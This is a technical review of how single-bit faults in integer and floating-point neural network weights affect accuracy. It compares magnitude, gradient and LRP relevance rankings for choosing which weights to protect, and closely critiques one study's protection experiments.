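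$\Delta w$ is the same size for every weight in the group, so only the gradient distinguishes them. To compare weights across groups, an engineer would multiply each gradient by its group's scale. The order is the same for flips in any other bit. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) shows this with a derivative in which each bit contributes a constant times the layer's step size.

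Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error in a neuron's sum when each bit of its $B$-bit integer weights flips with probability $p$. When flips are rare, the main term is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i a_i^2$$

This term depends on the inputs $a_i$ but not on the weights. With eight bits, the top bit accounts for three quarters of it.

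Both magnitude and relevance therefore rank small weights too low in this format. A weight of zero comes last under either score, even though a flip in it does as much harm as a flip in any other weight with the same gradient.

The damage from a flipped bit can depend heavily on the input that the weight multiplies. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 runs, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) above 100. They traced representative failures to single bits that could each cause a collapse alone. All of these bits were in weights that multiply the same activation. That activation reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2 of zero, so the same flip disturbs the sum about 30 times more in these weights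 than in others. The gradient includes the activation as a factor, so a gradient ranking would place such weights higher. Relevance includes both the activation and the weight as factors, so it can rank the small weights among them lower.

*DeepHammer* (2020), an attack on 8-bit networks, also ranks bits by gradient first. It then flips the top-ranked bits and computes the actual loss, which guards against errors in the gradient estimate.

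### The same faults in the small network

The next table shows how the output of 2.1 changes when one weight is deleted, reversed in sign or increased by 4. The increase of 4 represents the kind of fixed shift an integer flip causes.

| Connection | Weight | Relevance | Deletion | Sign flip | Adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 | +8.0 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
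| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +4.0 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | −4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −2.6 | +5.2 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 | +6.4 |

For five of the six weights, relevance exactly predicts the effect of deletion. For example, deleting the first-layer weight of 0.5 lowers the output by 1.0, which equals its relevance. The exception is the first-layer weight of 1. Deleting it leaves hidden unit 2 with a sum of −0.4, which the ReLU replaces with zero, so the output falls by only 0.8.

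According to the estimate, flipping the sign of the first-layer weight of 0.5 should lower the output by 2.0. The output actually falls by 1.3, because hidden unit 1 was contributing only 1.3 and the ReLU keeps its contribution from going below zero. Because of such cut-offs, the output weight of 0.5 does the second most damage when its sign flips, although it ranks fourth by relevance.

Adding 4 produces a different order again. The first-layer weight of 0.5 comes first and the output weight of 0.5 second, so faults in the two smallest weights do the most damage. No ReLU switches on or off, so each resulting change is exactly four times the gradient.

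A real flip of the top bit would lower the positive weights, and the ReLU would limit some of the damage. Subtracting 4 from the first-layer weight of 0.5 lowers the output by 1.3, while subtracting 4 from the output weight of 0.5 lowers it by 6.4. Even ranking by gradient can put weights in the wrong order when the shift is this large.

The estimate also fails for neurons that are switched off, where a weight can score zero on every calibration sample and still be critical. If hidden unit 2 had a bias of −2, its sum would be −0.4, and its incoming weights would have zero relevance and zero gradient. But adding 4 to its incoming weight of 1 would raise the sum to 7.6 and the output by 3.8.

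### Flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers

Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides a floating-point weight by a power of two. The number 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its exponent field holds 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping each of its highest bits in turn gives these values:

| Flipped bit | Exponent field | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | 120 | −0.01 | Sign flip |
| 30 | 248 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | Multiplied by 2¹²⁸ |
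| 29 | 56 | 5.4 × 10⁻²² | Divided by 2⁶⁴ |
| 28 | 88 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | Divided by 2³² |
| 27 | 104 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Divided by 2¹⁶ |
| 26 | 112 | 0.000039 | Divided by 256 |
| 25 | 124 | 0.16 | Multiplied by 16 |
| 24 | 122 | 0.04 | Multiplied by 4 |
| 23 | 121 | 0.02 | Multiplied by 2 |
| 22 (top of fraction) | 120 | 0.0139 | Multiplied by 1.39 |

In *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues do the same arithmetic for the most common exponent in LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The exponent field is 121, which gives a power of two of 2⁻⁶. Flipping bit 30 changes the field to 249, which gives 2¹²², and flipping bit 29 changes it to 57, which gives 2⁻⁷⁰. When the researchers flipped the 32 bits of one weight one at a time, only the flip in bit 30 reduced accuracy significantly, from 99% to about 10%.

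#### Bit 29 usually deletes the weight

Bit 29 adds 64 to the exponent field when it is 1, so flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, which in practice deletes the weight. The bit is 1 in every weight with an absolute value of at least 2⁻⁶³ and less than 2, and trained weights are nearly always in this range. Those in Malekzadeh and colleagues' network lie between −0.6 and 0.6. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) found that the two exponent bits just below the top one are almost always 1 in ResNet-18.

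Weight times gradient is therefore the right first-order score for most bit-29 flips, including those in the Shiraz study's published algorithm. But while the flip reduces a weight of 1.99 to nearly zero, it turns a weight of 2 into 2⁶⁵, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. Flipping bit 29 in just one weight of 2 or more can therefore ruin a network. Ranking by magnitude puts all such weights at the top, but ranking by relevance may not.

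Experiments also suggest that ordinary bit-29 flips do little damage. *Bi-LORD* (Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues, 2025) injected 600 single flips at each bit position of a LeNet-5 whose weights were all smaller than 1 in absolute value. Flips in bits 26 to 29 mostly left accuracy unchanged. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) found about 1.56 million flips that each made one of five networks lose more than a tenth of its accuracy, and all of them changed a 0 to a 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight, so shrinking a single weight, even to almost zero, never did that much damage. Relevance is therefore most accurate for faults that rarely matter on their own, though they may matter when they affect many weights at once.

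#### Bit 30 can make almost any weight critical

Flipping bit 30 multiplies a nonzero weight smaller than 1 in absolute value by 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, unless the weight is too small for the ordinary format. A weight of exactly zero becomes 2. A weight of 1 becomes infinity, and one between 1 and 2 becomes NaN ("not a number"). For weights of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, so flipping it reduces the weight to zero or nearly zero.

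A zero activation cancels a faulty weight if the weight is finite, but not if it is NaN, as *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) points out. An infinite weight times zero also gives NaN, which can then spread through the later layers.

*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) extends the first-order estimate to exponent bits by treating the bit as a continuous quantity and differentiating the loss with respect to it. The result is proportional to weight times gradient, so relevance seems to be a suitable score for bit 30 as well.

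However, a straight-line estimate is unreliable for a change this large. A flip turns 0.01 into 3.4 × 10³⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰ into 3.4 × 10²⁸. The first result is a hundred million times larger, but either can outweigh every other number in the network. Almost any weight with a nonzero input can therefore be critical, even one at the bottom of a magnitude or relevance ranking.

The weight's sign matters more than its score here. Bacellar and colleagues show that when a neuron is active, ReLU passes on a positive error in full but limits a negative error to the size of the neuron's activation. A huge positive weight therefore passes on a huge value, while a huge negative weight only sets its neuron's output to zero on the inputs that use it.

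Hong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In 18 of their 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. Most of these weights were positive, although negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers. The remaining network used PReLU, a function that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable, compared with 50% in the same design with ReLU. Azziz and colleagues likewise found that at least half of their bit-30 flips significantly reduced accuracy.

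Ranking weights helps little against flips of bit 30, because so many weights are vulnerable to them. Hong and colleagues estimated the share at 42% in VGG-16. Even with a perfect ranking, protecting 1% of the weights would cover only about one in 42 of the vulnerable ones. It makes more sense to protect bit 30 in every weight.

But when Levy and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit (bit 30) of the weight with the best score, a VGG network lost 82% of its accuracy, while flipping the same bit in one randomly chosen weight had no measurable effect across 15 runs. If more than 40% of the weights were vulnerable, as Hong and colleagues found, 15 random choices would almost certainly have included one. If the random result is right, weight times gradient does help predict which weights are vulnerable to a flip of bit 30. Hong and colleagues' evidence is much broader, though, since they tested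 every bit of every weight in eight networks.

#### The remaining exponent bits

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports that, in two small networks, 91% to 93% of the bit flips that reduced accuracy by more than 10% were in bit 30. A few were in bits 25 and 26, probably because these are the highest bits below bit 30 that are often 0 in an ordinary weight, and changing a 0 to a 1 there makes the weight larger. For example, flipping bit 26 changes a weight of 0.005 to 1.28, but it changes a weight of 0.01 to almost zero because that bit is already 1.

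The same bit position can therefore need different scores in different weights. *TreeFI* (2026) reports a similar dependence for activations, based on 65,536 flips injected at each of two bit positions in one layer. It recommends sampling faults by value as well as by bit position.

### A class score is not a decision

Even where relevance predicts the change in the class score correctly, the prediction may stay the same. The decision depends on the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. Under the basic rule, deleting a weight narrows that gap by about

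$$R_w^{(c)} - R_w^{(r)}$$

where the two terms are the weight's relevance for the correct class $c$ and for the rival $r$. A weight that supports both classes equally can have high relevance for the correct one, yet deleting it leaves the gap unchanged. Another weight may have no relevance for the correct class but hold the rival back, so deleting it can change the decision.

The size of the gap matters too. Deleting the first-layer 0.5 lowers the small network's output from 2.1 to 1.1. The prediction would stay the same if a second class had a fixed score of 0.6, but would change if that score were 1.5. Some images are therefore much easier to disturb than others. In Ruospo and colleagues' tests of an object detector, a picture of several horses produced more unsafe faults in every layer than the other images did, and in one case the faulty network detected only a single sheep.

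In the study of segmentation networks, flipping the sign of one of the six output biases was unlikely to change the winning class. The effect of flipping bit 30 in a bias depended on the bias's sign and on how often the network predicted each class. If the flip produces a huge positive bias, the network can predict that class everywhere. A huge negative bias stops the network from predicting the class, which it may seldom have predicted before.

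A score based on the gradient of the loss takes the rival classes into account, but training pushes the average gradient towards zero. The first term that the estimate leaves out, half the curvature times $(\Delta w)^2$, may then be larger than the term it keeps. The loss can also increase without changing any predictions.

### Many faults at once

Each weight is scored as if all the others were intact. This is a poor assumption at high error rates, because faults can weaken or strengthen one another's effects.

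In the small network, deleting the first-layer weight of 0.5 lowers the output by 1.0, and deleting the output weight of 1 lowers it by 1.3. The sum, 2.3, is more than the entire output. Deleting both lowers the output by only 1.3, because they lie on the same path and deleting the output weight already removes everything that deleting the first-layer weight would. Adding 4 to each weight raises the output by 8.0 and 5.2 separately but by 45.2 together, which is more than the sum, because the larger activation is multiplied by the larger output weight.

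Faults within one filter can cancel in a similar way. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, show that flipping the signs of two weights changes the filter's sum by

$$-2(w_i a_i + w_j a_j)$$

If the two products of weight and input have opposite signs, the second sign flip partly cancels the effect of the first. This is common in filters that detect edges, because they have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, while neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. When Galil and colleagues attacked only the first layer of ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, one sign flip reduced accuracy by 59.5% and two reduced it by 53.7%.

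The problem remains even if the engineer measures the effect of each fault individually instead of estimating it. Levy and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of each weight in a network of 50,000 weights, one at a time, and ranked the bits by the resulting loss. Flipping the 35 highest-ranked bits together removed 97% of the accuracy, but flipping the 140 highest-ranked together removed only 89%.

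They also tested a more restricted attack that keeps every faulty weight within its normal range. Choosing 70 flips at once reduced the VGG network's accuracy by 8%. Choosing the 70 flips seven at a time, and recalculating the gradients before each round, reduced it by 84%. An engineer can't update a ranking this way as damage accumulates, because they have to choose which weights to protect before any fault occurs.

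## What the scores cost to compute

Engineers compute a ranking once, usually on a workstation. The protection itself then costs memory and time for as long as the device runs.

Magnitude is the cheapest ranking. For VGG-16, a program only has to read 138 million weights (about 553 MB) and sort them.

### Testing every bit

Exhaustive fault injection takes by far the most computation of the ranking methods, but it measures the damage from each flip instead of estimating it. VGG-19's convolutions have 20,018,880 weights of 32 bits each, which makes 640,604,160 possible single-bit flips, so Schmedding and colleagues put an exhaustive test at about 640 million experiments. Each experiment runs the faulty network on a whole set of images. Their 26,000 experiments on three networks took more than six machine-years. At that rate, testing every single-bit flip in VGG-19's convolutions would take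 about 150,000 machine-years. They also report 19.9 billion double-bit faults, but they count every pair of bits twice.

Even with only 100 images, testing every bit of VGG-16 would take about 31 years on an Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics card running at peak speed. Yeom and colleagues list 15.5 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) for one image, and the network has 4.4 billion bits, so the test needs about 6.9 × 10²¹ multiply-adds. Becking and colleagues give the card's peak speed as 14.2 trillion floating-point operations a second, and the estimate counts each multiply-add as two operations.

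A more efficient program would store the intact network's activations and recompute only from the faulty layer onward. This would cut the time to under four years, because about 90% of VGG-16's weights are in its dense layers, which do less than 1% of the multiply-adds.

Engineers therefore usually inject faults at random. According to Schmedding and colleagues, 1,000 of these experiments are enough to estimate a network's overall failure rate to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence. But a random sample gives almost no information about which untested weights are critical.

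In *ISimDL*, Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023) estimate that the computing needed for a complete fault-injection campaign on leading networks grows more than tenfold every two years. They choose which faults to inject first using a score that takes little computing. For weights, the score is a sum of gradients over any number of inputs, from one to a full data set. In their tests, up to 60% of the faults chosen this way were critical, after fewer than 100 injections.

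### What LRP costs per sample

LRP needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass per sample. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives a general procedure with four steps for each layer:

1. Run the activations forward through a copy of the layer whose weights the rule has modified. This gives each neuron's denominator.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its denominator.
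3. Pass the quotients backward through the copy, as if they were gradients.
4. Multiply the results by the activations to get the relevance of the neurons below.

The backward pass can also return a gradient for every weight in the copy. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives that weight's relevance.

The forward and backward passes account for nearly all the computation. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it computes one set of results for the neurons and another for the weights. A training step therefore takes about as much as three forward passes. The basic rule takes the same amount, because it uses the original layer and the sums already stored.

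Other rules take more computation. The gamma rule needs an extra forward pass through the modified copy. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ also needs an extra forward pass, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) runs it through a copy that keeps only the positive weights. With $\beta = 1$, the program also needs a forward and backward pass through a copy for the negative contributions, so the whole calculation takes as much computation as about seven forward passes.

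The next table applies these counts to VGG-16 and 100 images, ten from each class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. It compares the results with the count for one training epoch, a single pass through all 50,000 training images. Yeom and colleagues enlarge the images to 224 by 224 pixels, so the figure of 15.5 billion multiply-adds applies, and an epoch takes about 2,300 trillion multiply-adds.

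| Rule | Cost per image, in forward passes | Multiply-adds for 100 images | Share of one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic or epsilon | 3 | 4.7 trillion | 0.20% |
| Gamma, or $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ | 4 | 6.2 trillion | 0.27% |
| $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ | 7 | 10.9 trillion | 0.47% |

At the RTX 6000's peak speed, the slowest of these rules would take about 1.5 seconds. Real programs run below peak speed, but the computation is still small. Testing every bit on the same images, without reusing stored activations, takes about 1.5 billion times as much computation as the basic rule.

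The number of samples grows with the number of classes. ImageNet, a much larger image collection, has 1,000 classes, so ten images per class makes 10,000. Its training set has about 1.28 million images, so processing those 10,000 under the basic rule takes about 0.8% as much computation as an epoch.

LRP also stores a running total for each weight. For VGG-16, these totals take another 553 MB of memory, in addition to the activations of the current batch.

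### Absolute values for each sample

The method takes absolute values for each sample, so the program can't use the usual sum of gradients over a batch. Keeping a separate gradient for each image in VGG-16 takes 553 MB per image, or 55 GB for a batch of 100. The program can instead process one image at a time, which takes the same number of multiplications but requires reading all the weights from memory again for every image.

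For dense layers there is a shortcut. Under the basic rule, a weight's relevance on sample $n$ is $w_{ij}\, a_i^{(n)} s_j^{(n)}$, where $s_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ divided by its sum $z_j$. The absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, so

$$\sum_n \left|R_{w_{ij}}^{(n)}\right| = |w_{ij}| \sum_n \left|a_i^{(n)}\right| \left|s_j^{(n)}\right|$$

The sum on the right is a matrix product over the batch, so the program never has to store a separate gradient for each image. This doesn't work for convolutions, where the program must add up a weight's messages over all positions before taking the absolute value. But VGG-16's convolutions have only about 14.7 million weights, so storing separate gradients for 100 images would take 5.9 GB instead of 55 GB.

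### Measured running times

Becking and colleagues measured how much LRP slowed the training of quantized networks. They computed weight relevance on every batch with Zennit, a software package for LRP. Compared with the same training without LRP, an epoch took about 1.2 times as long for a speech network made only of dense layers, 2.4 times as long for VGG-16 and 3.2 times as long for ResNet-18.

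The choice of rules explains much of the difference. Zennit runs one extra forward pass, layer by layer. It then runs one extra backward pass for dense layers, which used the epsilon rule, and two for convolutional layers, which used the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 1$.

For VGG-16, computing relevance for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images added 1.4 times the length of a normal epoch. At that rate, 100 images would add about 0.3% of a normal epoch, close to the estimates in the table. Becking and colleagues consider their timings an upper bound, because a program could compute relevance less often or reuse passes that training already runs.

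Soroush and colleagues say LRP takes little computation, which is plausible, but they report neither a running time nor the number of samples they used. They also criticize earlier ranking methods for depending on data, although LRP depends on data too.

### How many samples are enough

The best evidence on how many samples LRP needs comes from Yeom and colleagues' tests on small networks. They scored the hidden neurons using between 1 and 200 samples per class, removed the lowest-ranked third, and measured accuracy on the training data. Ranking by magnitude preserved accuracy better than LRP on all three datasets when LRP used one sample per class, but LRP did better on all three with five. Increasing from five samples to 100 made almost no difference.

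The ranking stabilized almost as quickly. The researchers checked how many of the 250 neurons ranked highest with ten samples per class were also in the top 250 with other sample sizes. The overlap was 16% to 70% with one sample per class, 89% to 92% with five, and 93% to 95% with 200.

For the image networks they did not retrain, they used ten images per class, or 20 in total for telling cats from dogs and 30 for a task with three ImageNet classes.

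These numbers may be too low for ranking single weights under the basic rule. A single weight's score averages over less than a neuron's or a filter's, and the Taylor score was still improving at 100 samples per class in the same experiments.

Ten images per class is therefore a reasonable starting point. An engineer can score the weights on two separate sets of images and enlarge both sets until the top 1% of weights is nearly the same for each. Computing time seldom limits how large the sets can be. Schmedding and colleagues compute their gradient-based scores on the test data, which for ImageNet is 50,000 images. Running LRP with the basic rule on all of them would take about 4% of the computing time of a training epoch. Obtaining images that represent what the device will encounter may be harder.

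### The permanent cost of protection

The cost of protection depends on how many weights the engineer protects, whichever score selected them. Tripling 1% of the weights means storing two extra copies of each, which adds 2% to the model's memory. (This is twice the overhead that Soroush and colleagues report, although they also count 8 extra bytes per tripled weight.)

The device also needs a record of which weights have copies. This can be a mask with one bit for every weight in the network or a list of the protected weights' indices. The next table shows how much each part adds to the model's memory when 1% of the weights are protected.

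| Item | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra copies | 2% | 2% |
| Record as a one-bit mask | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Record as 32-bit indices | 1% | 4% |

For VGG-16 with 32-bit weights, the copies take about 11 MB, and the record takes 17 MB as a mask or 5.5 MB as indices. Indices take less memory than a mask if the engineer protects fewer than one weight in 32. With 8-bit weights, either kind of record takes more memory than the copies.

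Ranking by magnitude still requires a record of the list. The device can't reliably rebuild it from the stored weights, because a bit flip can change a weight's magnitude and therefore its rank.

The record also needs protection, because if a bit flips in an index, the program compares the two copies with the wrong weight and may overwrite an intact value. Storing each index three times raises the indices' storage overhead from 1% to 3% for a model with 32-bit weights.

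Software can take up far more space than this estimate. When Schmedding and colleagues protected 1% of VGG-19's convolution weights, the protection took 21 MB, while all the convolution weights together take only about 80 MB. They stored two copies of the protected weights and a mask in a sparse format from the deep learning library PyTorch. This format keeps four 64-bit coordinates with each convolution weight, so a 4-byte weight takes up 36 bytes. For 200,000 weights, the two copies and the mask come to about 21.6 MB, which accounts for nearly all of the overhead. Two plain copies and a list of 32-bit indices would take 2.4 MB.

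The 21 MB overhead is reported as only 0.09% because it is measured against all the memory in use while the network processes a batch of 256 images. It would be a much larger share on a small device that handles one image at a time.

Protection also adds running time, because the program has to compare the copies. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, Schmedding and colleagues found that running time increased by 1.4% when they protected 1% of the convolution weights and by 4.0% when they protected all of them. They checked the weights once per batch of 512 images. A car's vision system that checked them before every camera frame would spend a larger share of its time on checking.

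### When to compute the scores again

Fine-tuning and quantization change the weights, so either can change both the magnitude and the relevance ranking. Quantization also changes the effect of a flip.

New input data can change the relevance ranking even if the weights stay the same. Becking and colleagues note that weight relevance can shift from one batch to the next.

Schmedding and colleagues found that the highest-scoring weights of ResNet-50 were concentrated in early layers when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, but in later layers when it was trained on ImageNet. The two versions differed in both weights and data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Still, an engineer shouldn't reuse a list of high-scoring weights from one trained version for another, even if the design is the same.

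Computing new scores takes little work, but the device also needs the indices of the newly selected weights and new copies of those weights. For 1% of VGG-16, the indices take up about 5.5 MB and the copies about 11 MB. The device can make the copies itself only if its stored weights are intact, since otherwise it may copy a fault. Sending the update to a satellite could therefore be harder than computing the ranking.

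## Tests of relevance ranking under bit flips

Relevance scores take little computation, but they are useful only if protecting the highest-scoring weights keeps a network more accurate than protecting the largest weights. Soroush and colleagues at Shiraz University seem to be the only researchers who have compared the two rankings directly on single weights, and they report a large advantage for LRP. Their evidence that LRP finds weights whose corruption reduces accuracy is credible for one kind of fault, but their protection results are much harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear which weights the faults affected.

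### How the Shiraz study ranked the weights

Soroush and colleagues tested AlexNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using copies of both networks already trained on ImageNet. Both test sets have ten classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, and they don't explain how they adapted the networks. The adaptation affects the scores because LRP starts from the output of one class, and a newly trained output layer would distribute relevance differently from the original.

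They used LRP's epsilon rule for dense layers, its gamma rule for convolutions and its basic rule for what they call ReLU layers. A ReLU has no weights and passes relevance on unchanged, so the basic rule shouldn't affect any weight's score. They justify the basic rule by saying it focuses on positive contributions, but it treats positive and negative contributions alike. They give no values for $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$.

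With these rules, if $\varepsilon$ is small, most of the scores are very close to Taylor scores, which multiply each weight by the gradient of the class score. LRP starts at the output and uses only the epsilon rule through the dense layers, which hold about 96% of AlexNet's weights and 89% of VGG-16's. The gamma rule can change only the scores in the convolutions, which hold the remaining weights.

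The program then sorts all the network's weights in a single list and stores three copies of each weight in the top 1%, which is about 600,000 weights in AlexNet and 1.3 million in VGG-16. For comparison, Soroush and colleagues did the same for the 1% of weights with the largest magnitude and for a random 1%.

The paper cites published work for both ranking by magnitude and random selection, but its introduction describes that work differently. It cites Bertoa and colleagues for ranking by magnitude, yet says they tripled whole neurons to guard against stuck bits in activation channels. It cites Yan and colleagues for random selection, yet says they searched for sensitive bits, such as exponent bits, and protected them. Magnitude and random selection are reasonable baselines, but outperforming them doesn't show that LRP outperforms the published methods.

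### Faults in the highest-ranked weights

The study's first experiment used no protection. The researchers flipped bits at increasing rates in the weights each method selected. The better a method is at finding critical weights, the more damage these faults should do.

On AlexNet, faults in the weights selected by LRP reduced accuracy most and raised the loss most steeply. Faults in the largest weights did moderate damage, and faults in random weights did the least. The order was the same on VGG-16. The researchers plot these results as curves and describe only the order in the text, not the size of the differences.

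Their algorithm flips bit 29, which normally changes from 1 to 0 and reduces a typical weight to almost zero. They say that this flip changes the weight significantly, but their example of a fault is a four-bit weight that changes from 0101 to 1101, where a 0 becomes a 1.

LRP should outperform magnitude ranking in this test, since weight times gradient is the right first-order score for deleting a weight. The result is therefore believable for deletion, but it doesn't show that LRP would also do better if the faults affected bit 30 or the bits of an 8-bit integer.

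#### Signed sorting

Sorting by signed relevance probably helps LRP here too, because the top of the list contains only weights that raise the score of the correct class. Deleting any of them tends to lower that score, and the effects add up. A list sorted by absolute relevance would also include weights whose deletion raises the score, which would offset some of the damage.

Signed sorting is riskier when the aim is protection, because it puts the strongest negative contributors last and would leave them unprotected. That order is defensible if every fault deletes a weight, because deleting a weight with a relevance of −0.5 raises the correct class's score by about 0.5. But if a flip in bit 25 makes the same weight 16 times larger, the score falls by about 7.5, provided no ReLU limits the change.

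#### The choice of layers

Flipping bits in the weights selected by LRP may also have done more damage because those weights were in more sensitive layers. A single relevance ranking for the whole network favours small layers, and AlexNet's first convolution has only 23,232 weights, compared with 37.7 million in its first dense layer.

Those layers may well be the fragile ones. Rahaman and colleagues flipped bits at a low rate in one layer at a time and recorded the loss of accuracy. In every network they studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile but held few of the weights, while the large late layers were robust. Choosing weights at random from the small early layers might therefore do more damage than choosing them at random from the whole network, and perhaps more than choosing them by magnitude.

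Ranking by magnitude can also favour small layers, so a preference for small layers doesn't necessarily explain LRP's advantage. But Soroush and colleagues don't report which layers the selected weights were in or compare the methods within a layer, so their results can't separate the effect of choosing certain layers from the effect of choosing certain weights within them.

#### From targeted faults to random ones

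Even if faults in LRP's top weights do great damage, protecting those weights may do little against random faults. At the study's rate of 10⁻⁴, AlexNet has 6,000 flips. Suppose these would reduce accuracy by 50 percentage points if they all fell in LRP's top 1% of weights. If they were spread randomly across the network, about 60 would fall in that 1%. If each flip contributed equally to the 50-point loss, protecting the top 1% would save only about half a percentage point.

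Damage rarely adds up so neatly, and the true saving could be smaller or larger.

### Protecting the top 1%

In the next experiment, Soroush and colleagues triplicated the 1% of weights that each method selected, then injected bit flips at increasing rates. AlexNet's accuracy fell by at most 2% with LRP selection, but dropped below 30% with magnitude selection and lower still with random selection. They report that LRP also did best on VGG-16, but give no accuracies for it in the text.

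They also say that their method improves AlexNet's reliability by over 60% at a rate of 10⁻⁴. They don't define reliability improvement, but the figure is probably the difference in accuracy between LRP and the other methods.

The meaning of these results depends on where the researchers injected the faults. The paper's algorithm injects them only into the top-ranked weights, and the text also says that the flips go into the critical weights. However, the researchers describe the fault injections in the later test of memory overhead as random. They also give a formula for the probability of a fault at a random bit, although the algorithm always flips bit 29.

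The algorithm can't be an exact record of the experiment, because it takes the majority vote first, then flips the bits and measures accuracy without voting again. If a program followed those steps literally, tripling would have no effect, and LRP would have done worst because the faults would hit the weights whose corruption does the most damage.

The next table shows how many of AlexNet's 6,000 flips each method would repair under three possible arrangements.

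| Where the flips land | LRP | Magnitude | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP's top 1% | All | Those in weights that are also in magnitude's top 1% | About 60 |
| Anywhere in the network | About 60 | About 60 | About 60 |
| The 1% that each method protects | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

#### If the flips landed in LRP's top 1%

This arrangement fits the reported results best. Repairing the weights on the LRP list fixes every fault, so accuracy hardly changes. Repairing the weights on the magnitude list fixes only the faults in weights that appear on both lists. That should still be more than random selection fixes, because relevance includes the weight itself as a factor, so large weights tend to score higher. This gives the reported order of LRP, then magnitude, then random selection.

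But this arrangement guarantees that LRP wins. If the faults had gone into the top 1% of weights by magnitude instead, protection by magnitude would have repaired them all and protection by LRP would have missed many. The experiment would confirm that deleting LRP's top weights does a lot of damage, but it would not show which weights to protect when faults can occur anywhere in memory.

#### If the flips landed anywhere

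Each method would repair about 60 flips and leave about 5,940. The 60 flips repaired under LRP would have to cause nearly all the damage for accuracy to stay within 2% with LRP but fall below 30% with magnitude ranking.

If all 60 flips were in bit 29, each would normally delete one of the network's 60 million weights, which is very unlikely to ruin the network. The exceptions are weights of 2 or more, but ranking by magnitude puts all of those at the top, so it should protect them at least as well as LRP does.

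If the flips were spread over all 32 bits instead, about 190 would hit bit 30. Any method that protects 1% of the weights would repair about two of them. If about 40% of the weights are vulnerable to such a flip, as Hong and colleagues' results suggest, about 75 of the remaining flips would be harmful in AlexNet, so LRP could not have kept the loss to 2%.

#### If each method's own weights were struck

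Voting would then repair nearly all the faults with every method. It fails only if the same bit flips in two of a weight's three copies. Even if all 6,000 flips hit bit 29 and were spread at random over the copies of the protected weights, only about 20 weights would have two wrong copies. Accuracy should therefore have stayed high with all three methods, so this arrangement doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed with magnitude ranking.

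The paper doesn't make clear which arrangement Soroush and colleagues used, and they may have used one it doesn't describe. As it stands, the protection experiment is weak evidence that LRP protects a network better against random bit flips.

### The memory needed for a 5% loss of accuracy

Soroush and colleagues also compared how much memory each method adds at a rate of 10⁻⁴ for a target accuracy loss of 5%.

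| Protection | AlexNet, 242 MB | VGG-16, 522 MB |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 200% | 200% |
| Chosen by magnitude | 21% | 16% |
| Chosen by LRP | 1% | 1% |

For AlexNet, ranking by magnitude would therefore add about 51 MB and ranking by LRP about 2.4 MB. For VGG-16, they would add about 84 MB and 5 MB, respectively.

This may be the most useful comparison in the study, since engineers usually want to meet an accuracy target with as little memory as possible. The researchers say they injected faults at the specified rate, "progressively increasing" until accuracy fell by up to 5%. But it isn't clear whether they increased the rate or the number of faults, or how they found the smallest share of weights to protect.

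The percentages are also hard to reconcile, since storing three copies of 1% of the weights should add 2% to memory. If the 1% in the table is added memory, LRP protected only 0.5% of the weights, while magnitude protected 10.5% in AlexNet. If the figures are the shares of weights protected, LRP adds 2% to memory and magnitude adds 42%. Magnitude adds 21 times as much memory as LRP under either reading, but only about 10 times as much if the researchers counted the two methods differently.

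The location of the faults also matters. If they were deletions spread over the whole network, triplicating 10.5% of AlexNet's weights would repair about 630 of the 6,000, while triplicating 0.5% would repair about 30. Both networks would lose 5% of their accuracy only if the 30 repairs restored as much accuracy as the 630. Deleting one weight in 10,000 at random also probably would not lower accuracy by 5%, and if it did not, neither network would need protection.

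The figures are easier to explain if the faults were in LRP's top 1%. The 21% would then be how far down the magnitude list the researchers had to go to cover enough of those weights. Many of the weights with the highest relevance would be among the largest 10% or 20% in AlexNet, and the two rankings would be more alike than the difference in overhead suggests.

### What the study leaves out

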